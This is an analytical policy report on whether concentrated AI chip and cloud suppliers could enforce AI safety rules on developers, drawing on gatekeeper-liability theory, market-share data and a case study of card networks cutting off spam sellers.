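# Concentrated Hardware Suppliers as Enforcers of AI Safety Requirements

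## What chip suppliers control and what enforcement would mean

Developers train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, and a few companies supply nearly all of the advanced ones. Because a developer cannot build a large model without chips, some people propose that the suppliers write safety rules into their sales contracts, or build controls into the chips, and cut off buyers who break the rules. A private party that can prevent misconduct by withholding something others need is called a gatekeeper. Other industries have long had gatekeepers, such as card networks that drop merchants who sell illegal goods and app stores that refuse apps. Chip companies already do a narrower version of the job for the United States government, which relies on them to keep certain chips out of certain countries.

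On 30 November 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, announced that it will require some neoclouds outside the United States to run a software tool called Fleet Intelligence, with which they show American export auditors which chips they hold and where. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A seller now sets a condition on its customers, in this case about where the chips are, and checks it after the sale. Nvidia or another supplier might be able to use the same leverage to make customers test AI models before releasing them. Customers would have to believe the threat, and the public would have to accept that a chip company is the right body to make it.

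### From the lithography machine to the AI model

The supply chain starts with machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines for it. This stage is therefore a chokepoint, meaning it has so few providers that a customer who loses access to one can hardly find another. ASML sells to a small number of chip factories. It could cut off a factory, which would also hurt everyone the factory supplies, but it could not single out one careless AI developer several steps further down the chain.

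Most chip designers own no factories and pay a foundry to make their chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, is by far the largest foundry. Its market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every kind. For advanced chips, TSMC's share is higher, at over 90% as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Washington think tank CSIS.

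Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4%. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in that quarter, as Evertiq reported in *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), but it is mostly not an alternative to TSMC for AI processors. 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, attributes the growth to orders for PCs and laptops, for the smaller chips that surround AI processors, and for memory during a general shortage. TSMC's advanced production lines, meanwhile, ran full on AI orders. Nvidia, AMD and Google all send their main AI designs to TSMC, so a customer who leaves one designer for another still has to wait for TSMC's capacity.

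AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A buyer can in principle switch among the three, but during a shortage the others have little spare supply.

Most proposals focus on chip design, where estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to 90%. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), published in August, puts it at 90% for AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026), published in November, cites industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times's *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), published the same day, reports that Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. These figures probably don't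 contradict each other, because a count of computing power includes the chips Google has built for its own use, most of which are left out of a count of chips on the open market.

Many of the figures below are in H100-equivalents, the unit the research group Epoch AI uses to count computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplying by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU, Google's own AI chip, comes to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The shares below are rough because specifications on paper differ from speed in practice and most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

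TPUs are the most serious alternative to Nvidia. Until 2026 Google was their only direct buyer, and everyone else had to rent. Then, within two days in October 2026, OpenAI said it plans to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's filing to sell shares showed about $400 billion of commitments tied to them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*. Broadcom, through which Google gets the chips, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports one analyst's forecast that Google could do so, though forecasts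 two years out are uncertain in this industry.

However, Chen (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia was extending its lead into inference, the running of finished models. Start-ups had seen inference as their opening. Huxiu counts about 150 companies developing AI chips and reports that AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells), more than doubled its data-centre revenue to $6.7 billion in a quarter. Yet Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products. Software is a large part of the reason. Koh explains that programs using CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary toolkit, tie a firm's whole codebase to Nvidia's hardware, so changing supplier means rewriting code. CSIS estimates that a newcomer also pays more than $500 million for the design of a leading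 AI chip alone.

Customers in China have gone furthest in replacing Nvidia, largely because American rules gave them no choice. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips, measured in units, and Huawei had 28%. Nvidia's shipments there had fallen 44% in a year while Huawei's had risen 86%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment site's summary of figures from the market researcher IDC. Huawei had already passed Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power by April, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This large substitution took place in a small market, since Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

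Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro in the United States and Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan then build the chips into machines. They are a poor chokepoint because there are many of them and buyers can easily switch. They still matter because they often know who the next buyer is when the chip designer does not.

Ownership is also concentrated at the next stage, among the cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers" with the largest data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly a quarter. All five except Meta rent out part of what they own.

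AI developers are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that these two companies and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. A chip designer that wanted to discipline one of these developers would, in most cases, have to put pressure on its cloud provider. That may change if developers buy their own chips and deal with suppliers directly. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers themselves.

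A company that loses access at any of these stages soon falls behind, because everyone else keeps buying. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, if a company kept its chips but could get no more, its share of world capacity would fall by about 70% in one year and 90% in two.

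### Which rules a supplier could enforce

An access condition limits who may buy or receive the product, and the supplier applies it at or before delivery. A usage condition limits what the customer may do with the product after delivery. A safety requirement is a rule meant to limit harm from AI systems, such as a duty to test a model before release, as distinct from a rule about which country may own a chip. Because safety requirements are defined by their purpose, they can be either access conditions or usage conditions. Four sample rules show how much the form matters.

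| Rule | Form | Safety requirement? | What the supplier has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to this country | Access condition | No | Who the buyer is and where the chip goes next |
| Not above this number of chips | Access condition | Only if the cap is there to limit harm from AI | What the buyer already has, including rented chips and other suppliers' chips |
| No training run above this size without notice | Usage condition | Yes | What the chips compute, and for how long |
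| No release before testing | Usage condition | Yes | What the customer does with a finished model, on anyone's chips |

A cap on chips only loosely limits training, because a customer with fewer chips can do the same amount of computation by running them for longer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about a month, and 1,000 would pass it in under ten months.

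The rule about testing has little to do with chips. Once training ends, the developer can move the model to any hardware that will run it, and the release may come months after the developer's last dealings with the supplier.

Nearly all the rules that chip suppliers now enforce limit where chips may go or how much may be sent. American controls since October 2022 restrict which chips may go to China. A January 2025 rule would have capped the computing power that many other countries could import, but the Commerce Department dropped it that May. The department's new remote access rules, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide, extend the limits on who may have a chip to who may rent one. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill, would require exporters to fit data-centre AI chips with location checks, CSIS explains, to find out where a chip is and who has it. Nvidia has said it expects Congress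 to set limits based on types of chip, countries of concern and quantities.

American export law does forbid some uses of chips, chiefly in weapons and military intelligence. The European notice rule is a safety requirement, but it binds the developer, and no chip supplier enforces it.

A supplier can sometimes turn a usage condition into an access condition by making future sales depend on past conduct. For example, it could refuse to sell new chips to a developer that skipped its safety tests. The supplier still has to find out about the breach, but it can then act at the point of sale, where it has the most control.

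### The supplier's tools

Before delivery, a supplier can refuse to sell or, when supply is short, penalise customers by making them wait, without announcing a penalty. Nvidia has acknowledged giving chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood (2025) cites in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. American antitrust officials, who subpoenaed the company in 2024, were worried that it penalises buyers who also use other companies' chips. A supplier could use allocation to punish unsafe conduct too, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was punishing that or disloyalty.

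The supplier can also set usage conditions by contract. A contract can include any condition the parties will sign, but it binds only those parties. If Nvidia sells to a cloud company, Nvidia's terms apply to that company's tenants only if the company copies them into its own contracts.

After delivery, the supplier still provides drivers (the software through which a computer uses the chip), firmware (the code on the chip's own board), repairs and engineering help. It can withhold any of these, but the chips keep working with the old versions, so the pressure builds slowly as parts fail and new models need newer software. The most far-reaching tool is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip, its firmware or its sealed housing that reports on or limits how the chip is used. These mechanisms range from location checks, the mildest form, to chips that stop working without a fresh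 licence, which would be among the harshest.

### What would make the threat credible

A customer should take a supplier's threat seriously if the supplier can detect a breach and exclude the offender, and has reason to do so.

Violations of access conditions are far easier to detect. Nvidia can learn that a chip is in Singapore, but critics of the Chip Security Act point out, in CSIS's account, that a chip there might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The cloud company knows more, since it can see which tenant rents how many chips and for how long. The effect of exclusion depends on where the offender could go instead. A neocloud that rents out Nvidia chips would struggle, but Chinese developers can already turn to Huawei. Google designs its own chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and builds its own models. Rival chip designers couldn't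 stop it by refusing to supply it, so a rule that relied on chip designers would leave Google to police itself.

A supplier also needs a reason to enforce safety requirements that outweighs the lost sales. By Huxiu's figures, a top Nvidia chip sells for about $30,000 at a profit margin of around 75%, so refusing an order for 10,000 of them means giving up some $300 million in sales. Nvidia had opposed tighter export controls in the past, and it announced its tracking requirement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China, as Stanciuc notes in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026). Export law can penalize a chip company when its products end up in the wrong country, but a supplier faces no comparable penalty when a customer releases an untested model.

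## Theory of when a supplier can enforce rules on its customers

Legal scholars have argued for decades about when to hold one private party responsible for another's misconduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gave what became the standard account of this liability for gatekeepers, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. An accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign false accounts, because investors look for the signature. A chip supplier might similarly stop a reckless training run by refusing to deliver.

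Kraakman wanted to know when the law should punish gatekeepers who fail to act. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers would deter it.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little incentive to stop it on their own.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
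4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the friction that gatekeeping creates in dealings with innocent customers.

### Kraakman's conditions applied to AI chips

Penalties can fail when wrongdoers are too poor to pay, as Huang notes in a University of Chicago dissertation that treats gatekeeping as a form of precaution. That could matter in AI, where a model might do more damage than its developer could pay for. But the developers of the largest models are few, rich and well known, and a regulator can fine them without a chip company's help. Regulators' bigger problem is a lack of information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that oversight of the most advanced AI often relies on what the companies report about themselves. A gatekeeper is more useful when the developer is in a country that won't regulate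 it, because an American supplier can refuse to sell to a company that American courts can't fine.

Chip suppliers clearly meet the condition of lacking their own incentive to enforce the rules. Nvidia earns the same on a chip whether or not the customer tests its models. Courts and legislatures once assumed that market incentives would lead online platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) calls that assumption speculation. A supplier that meets the condition won't enforce safety requirements without a legal push. Huang instead lists an existing incentive as a qualification for a good gatekeeper, since the state then spends less on disciplining it. Zittrain's word-for-word quotation of the condition supports reading it as a lack of incentive, though Huang's point about state spending still holds.

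The law can discourage suppliers from monitoring their customers voluntarily. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive conduit for a defamatory newsletter and found it not liable. Four years later a New York court held Prodigy, a rival service, to the stricter standard for publishers because it had undertaken to screen its message boards. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. A chip company that monitors its customers without statutory backing takes a similar risk, because a plaintiff could later argue that the company had the data and should have acted.

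Reliable prevention is much harder for a chip supplier. Kraakman writes that gatekeepers must succeed "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Nvidia might reliably keep new chips from one named buyer if nobody resold them. It cannot reliably control the release of a finished model, or a company such as Google that designs its own chips.

How hard it is to detect a violation depends on the rule. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria; chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them; and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. A chip supplier can work as a bouncer fairly easily. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia gives the tool away and that it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Checking whether a developer tested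 a model properly is a chaperone's job. Lawyers and accountants can do this because they spend years inside a client's business, whereas a chip designer may never have dealt with the developer.

A supplier that acts as a bouncer, turning away prohibited customers, also burdens innocent ones. The American remote access rules of November 2026 require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, the sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed background checks now face a new layer of compliance.

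### When enforcing pays for the supplier

A supplier that cares only about profit will enforce a rule when the penalty it expects for not enforcing exceeds the profit it would lose by enforcing:

*q* × *F* > *s* × *M*

Here *M* is the margin (revenue minus the cost of making the product) on the sales at stake, and *s* is the share of that margin the supplier would lose by enforcing. *F* is the fine for not enforcing, and *q* is the chance that the supplier has to pay it.

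Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier has $1 billion of margin at stake and would lose a fifth of it, or $200 million, by enforcing the rules. If it has a 10% chance of being fined for doing nothing, the fine must exceed $2 billion for the expected penalty to be greater than the cost of enforcing.

Fines on gatekeepers can be far smaller than that. Huang cites fines of $85 million for the bank HSBC, for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing, and $780 million for Lafarge, a French cement maker that pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist groups. In the example, an $85 million fine would be too small even if the supplier were certain to pay it. A $780 million fine would be large enough only if the chance of punishment were above about 26%, and Lafarge's offense was much worse than careless screening.

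The formula also understates the fine needed, because it assumes that a supplier who enforces the rules runs no risk of being fined. In practice, enforcement misses some violations. If it only lowered the chance of punishment from 10% to 5%, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The formula also leaves out the cost of the checks.

By contrast, a supplier loses little by refusing a customer during a shortage, because another customer will buy the chips. If enforcement cost the supplier 2% of its margin instead of 20%, a fine above $200 million would be enough. The best time to ask a supplier to enforce safety requirements is therefore during a shortage, and its willingness will probably fall as supply catches up with demand.

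A gatekeeper's chance of punishment, *q*, depends heavily on how hard the government looks for the original wrongdoers. Huang compares two regimes that deter wrongdoers equally well, one with frequent detection and modest penalties, the other with rare detection and severe penalties. Gatekeepers whose job is to stop misconduct do less under the severe regime, because fewer wrongdoers are caught and so fewer gatekeepers have to explain why they let one through. For chips, this means that a supplier can supplement public inspection of AI developers but can't replace it. If nobody outside checks whether a developer tested its model, *q* is close to zero for the supplier too, and the size of the fine hardly matters.

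Governments could require suppliers to report suspicious customers rather than refuse to sell to them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modeled on anti-money-laundering rules, under which gatekeepers would meet their duty by reporting clients they suspect. A chip supplier under such a rule could report a customer and still make the sale, so it would lose much less margin than if it had to refuse. It would lose some because customers with something to hide would prefer a supplier without the duty.

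Governments can also order large companies to police others. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how American agencies have done so over two decades in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals. The agencies require a firm to write contracts that let it inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those it catches breaking the rules. Van Loo considers this promising for regulators short of resources, but warns that a bad design would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

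Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence looks a lot like the arrangement Van Loo describes, since Nvidia sets the condition, checks compliance and can withhold chips. For export rules, Nvidia's *F* includes any harm Congress might do to its foreign sales. For safety requirements, *F* is near zero, so a profit-seeking supplier has little reason to give up sales.

### When complying pays for the customer

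A customer will follow the supplier's rule when the loss it expects from breaking it exceeds the cost of complying:

*d* × *V* > *C*

*C* is the cost of complying, and *d* is the chance that the supplier cuts off a customer who breaks the rule. *V* is the value of continued supply. It should subtract the price, since a customer who gets no chips doesn't pay for them, and the value of the next-best option, since a refused customer will usually buy something else.

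Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $50 million and the next delivery is worth $400 million to the customer in this sense. The chance of a cut-off must then be above 12.5%, or one in eight, to deter a breach. If the supplier acts on every breach it finds, it needs to find more than one in eight. If it lets half of the offenders off with a warning, it needs to find more than one in four. But a developer that knows its supplier would lose $200 million by acting, and would face no fine for doing nothing, will treat *d* as close to zero however good the monitoring is.

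Rudometkin's reaction to Fleet Intelligence is an example of compliance that is a small burden compared with the supply at stake. He told Martin that if adopting the tool helped his company's customers get approved for GPUs, "by all means, we're going to do it".

Other conditions cost customers more. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia ordered foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A company with mostly Chinese tenants would have to give up a large part of its business to comply. Udinmwen also mentions a $2.8 million markup on the chips as the reason some buyers would take the risk. The markup is presumably for a server or a batch, since a single chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

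The markup shows that scarcity has two effects on the customer. It makes continued supply more valuable, because a refused customer can't easily buy elsewhere. But it also raises the price of diverted chips, and so the profit from breaking a rule against resale. The second effect doesn't apply to safety requirements such as testing, because skipping a test gives the customer nothing to resell. A shortage should therefore strengthen a threat to cut off supply over skipped tests more than the same threat over smuggling.

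A rival supplier can make the threat of a cut-off ineffective well before its chips are as good. If a rival could offer the customer with the $400 million delivery chips worth $300 million, being refused would cost that customer only $100 million, and the chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 50% to deter it. Once the rival's chips are worth $350 million, even a certain cut-off won't deter the customer, though those chips are still worth an eighth less. The suppliers could prevent this by all applying the same rule, if antitrust law let them agree on one.

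### Chips that are already delivered

Chips are durable, so once a customer has them the supplier can only threaten to withhold future deliveries and support. A developer could follow the rules until its last big order arrives and then ignore them. Splitting the order into batches helps because the developer could lose the remaining batches if it breaks the rules. After the final batch, the supplier can only withhold updates and support, which affects the developer slowly.

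How slowly this happens depends on how long chips stay useful, and estimates differ by a factor of two or more. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, puts the useful life at one to three years. It relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thought that heat and electrical stress limit GPUs to one or two years under normal AI workloads. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes six years as the emerging standard, because owners move older chips to lighter work.

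Neither estimate of chip life is very solid. The two-year figure comes from one anonymous engineer, and cloud companies have a reason to favor a six-year accounting schedule because it makes their profits look better. The difference matters a lot for enforcement, though. A customer that replaces its chips at a steady rate would lose half of its fleet in the first year after a cut-off if chips last two years, but only a sixth if they last six.

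Chips can also become worthless while they still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that once electricity and cooling for an H100 cost more than its output sells for, the chip's value approaches zero. Nvidia's later Blackwell system runs trained models four to five times faster than the H100, so a company that sells AI services on old chips may soon lose money on them. Losing access to new chips therefore hurts commercial developers. It has much less effect on a developer that wants to train one dangerous model and will accept a high electricity bill, and this is the customer that safety requirements most need to constrain.

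The durable-goods problem would mostly disappear if the supplier kept some control after the sale. In 2006, Zittrain expected that regulators would come to ask software makers for this. The makers might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after a user had misused them. A hardware-enabled mechanism that stops a chip from working without a fresh licence applies the same idea to a physical product, making the sale more like a rental.

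### Seeing and excluding

Political scientists have a parallel theory about states. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many global networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny access to an adversary, the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

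Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. *Incompatible Sovereignties* (Fu 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, recounts how the United States first used SWIFT to track terrorist financing and later to shut Iran out of global finance. The tracking helped with the exclusion, because a state has to know who is using a network before it can single anyone out. Nvidia's monitoring tool would give American export auditors a similar but modest ability to track chips abroad.

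According to Farrell and Newman, a state needs effective jurisdiction over the hub as well as suitable domestic institutions and norms, so their theory is an imperfect fit for a private supplier acting alone. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, whereas Nvidia has power only over its own customers. As Fu points out, a customer who moves from a Korean chip supplier to a Taiwanese one pays to switch but escapes the first supplier completely, while a customer who moves from one American cloud company to another is still under American law. Similarly, a customer could escape a safety rule that Nvidia set on its own by moving to AMD, but would face the same rule there if the American government had set it.

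The standard objection to using a chokepoint is that it drives people to build around it. Farrell and Newman themselves raise the problem of overuse and discuss how targeted states respond. Fu's example is that American restrictions on the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei led China to speed up its own chip development. In the customer's inequality, each use of the threat lowers *V* for the next use because alternatives improve, so a supplier that cares about its leverage in five years should use it sparingly now.

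The Chinese case probably overstates the danger for safety requirements. A Chinese developer can't comply with a rule based on nationality, so its only option is to replace the supplier. A developer facing a $50 million testing requirement can run the tests. Designing its own leading AI chip would, by CSIS's estimate, cost more than ten times as much, and the developer would still need a foundry to make it. Few companies would spend that to avoid one test. They might if they expected the rules to keep multiplying, or if they thought a foreign government was using safety as an excuse.

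### Where in the supply chain to enforce

The same two powers, of seeing and excluding, are useful for comparing the companies along the supply chain.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | Whom it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Each chip designer's orders | Chip designers, including Google |
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, and the location of chips that run its monitoring tool | Cloud companies, server makers and developers that buy directly |
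| Server maker | The next buyer and the delivery address | Any buyer, though most can go to another server maker |
| Cloud company | Each tenant, the type of work and the amount of computing | A single tenant, without touching the others |

Among hardware suppliers, a foundry has the most power to cut off customers but knows the least about how its chips will be used. TSMC could put pressure on Google, which depends on it for TPUs, while rival chip designers can't. But TSMC makes the chips long before anyone decides what to train on them. If it stopped making TPUs because of one untested model, it would also hurt every company that rents them, so Google could reasonably doubt that TSMC would carry out the threat.

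Server makers have the opposite weakness, because buyers can switch so easily that *V* is close to zero. They would be more useful for reporting violations than for refusing to supply violators.

Heim and colleagues propose using cloud companies and other "compute providers", firms that supply large-scale computing power, as enforcers. These firms would secure AI systems against theft, keep records of customers' use, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. There are few such firms, far fewer than banks, and each typically serves several AI developers. Heim and colleagues consider this approach more precise than controls on the chips themselves. It also avoids the durable-goods problem, because customers don't own the chips and the provider can end their access.

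Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably use billing records and basic data on how the hardware runs to tell large-scale training from inference and count how much computing each job has used. It could therefore enforce a rule such as "no training run above this size without notice". Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it can't see what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the data. They also list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer may disguise one kind of workload as another.

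A cloud company might enforce a testing rule without seeing any tests if somebody else ran them. The tasks Heim and colleagues give to providers include checking whether a model has the right licence or certificate before it runs on their machines. A provider can do this without assessing the model itself. The check requires a public body or an independent tester to issue the certificates, and it does not cover models that developers publish for anyone to run on their own hardware.

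The cloud companies' main weakness as enforcers is their incentives. Microsoft is a major partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have close ties to Anthropic, so enforcing rules could put profits from some of their most valuable relationships at risk. Google and others also train their own models. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover computing that a company provides to itself, but a company is unlikely to refuse itself service, so only an outside inspector could enforce the rules in those cases. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work would move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments joined in. Their case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

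Several enforcement points together could deter a customer that none could deter alone. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article about fraud in securities markets, extends the theory to gatekeepers whose power to deter depends on one another. It finds gaps where different firms each handle part of the work, and suggests compelling them to cooperate. Suppose a chip designer and a cloud company each have a 10% chance of catching a breach, which is below the 12.5% needed to deter the customer in the earlier example. If their checks are independent and either one's discovery leads to a cut-off, the combined chance is 19%, and the customer complies. If both rely on the same form that the customer filled in, the combined chance is still 10%.

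## Measured effects of cutting off payments and domain names

Businesses that advertised counterfeit pills, watches and software through spam email needed a web address and a way to take card payments. Between 2009 and 2012, domain companies, brand owners and card networks tried to take away one or the other. Computer scientists who were tracking the spam measured the effects and how easily the sellers switched to other suppliers.

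### How card networks reach merchants

A card payment involves five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, the merchant's acquiring bank, and the merchant. The acquiring bank holds the merchant's card account and is responsible to the network for that merchant. When the cardholder buys something online, the merchant sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which forwards the request over the network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank can check the cardholder's balance, the country, the amount and a four-digit category code for the merchant's business, such as 5912 for pharmacies. If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside and transfers it later, often within a day.

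Card networks write their rules into contracts with banks and payment processors, so Visa cannot close a shop's account directly and has to put pressure on the acquiring bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes penalties that include fines that rise with each round of violations and, as a last resort, loss of the right to open merchant accounts.

Acquiring banks also risk their own money, because cardholders can contest a charge months after paying, and the bank pays if the merchant has vanished. Banks therefore treat some types of business, such as online pharmacies, as high-risk. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk merchant can pay 10% or more. Its bank also commonly holds back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant can lose all of that money if someone complains of a crime.

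In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules, classifying online pharmacies as high-risk and requiring $100 million in equity capital from any bank that signed up new high-risk online merchants. At about the same time, brand owners, payment companies and the White House's intellectual property coordinator agreed on a way to handle complaints. A brand owner buys something from a suspect site and sends the evidence to the card network. The network identifies the bank that took the payment and tells it to deal with the merchant or face a fine.

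Nvidia likewise reaches a neocloud's tenants only through the neocloud. But unlike an acquiring bank, which has to pay when its merchant cheats someone, a neocloud owes no refund when a tenant releases an untested model.

### What spammers found hardest to replace

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, followed spam from the email to the bank. The researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped those with nearly identical pages. Most of the shops belonged to a few sales programs, which ran the websites, took the payments and paid spammers a commission of 30% to 50% for bringing in customers. The researchers identified 45 such programs selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software.

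The researchers then tried to place 120 orders for spam-advertised goods with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of the orders, and 56 of those settled. The card issuer told the researchers which bank had received each payment. Thirteen banks had handled the 76 authorised orders, and three of them took the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, measured by volume of spam. One of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for more than 60%.

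The 95% figure is an extrapolation. The researchers couldn't buy from each of the 69,000 domains, so they assumed that all sites in a program used the same bank. Their orders support this assumption, with two exceptions.

Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, were also concentrated, and one Russian registrar, NauNet, had sold nearly 40% of the domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another in minutes from any of roughly 900 accredited registrars, often for under a dollar. Replacing a bank was much harder. The researchers found no middleman who would set up a card account in less than five days, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that a seller who lost its bank might spend weeks finding another and lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue.

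Although the world has thousands of banks, the chokepoint was the few that would knowingly take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many programs had changed banks by then, but only one bank in the new orders was missing from the original list.

The pool of willing banks grew over a longer period. McCoy and colleagues saw 30 acquiring banks over about two years, and five of them handled only one or two purchases each. Banks can enter this business just by deciding to accept riskier customers. Nobody can become an alternative to Nvidia or TSMC that quickly, though a neocloud can open fairly fast by buying their chips.

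### What happened after complaints

The 2011 study had shown where the sellers were vulnerable, but few people had tried to exploit that weakness until November 2011, when a major software company began to complain systematically about the accounts that took payments for counterfeit copies of its products. *Priceless* measured the results by combining the researchers' own test orders with records of about 170 complaints against the accounts of more than 25 sales programs.

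The researchers tracked 40 programs, 25 of which sold pharmaceuticals and 15 software. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded. Each successful order returned a label that identified the merchant account, so the researchers could see when a program stopped using one account and where it took its next payment. They compared 48 abandoned accounts that had received a recorded complaint with 185 that had not.

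| Next order after an account fell out of use | All, no complaint | All, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint | Pharmacy, no complaint | Pharmacy, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) |
| Different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) |
| No order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) |

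Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, since a gap as large as the one between 36% and 10% would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. A merchant that moved also usually lost its held-back revenue, which the researchers estimated at more than $1 million in many cases. A complaint cost the brand owner little more than the price of a test purchase, a few tens of dollars.

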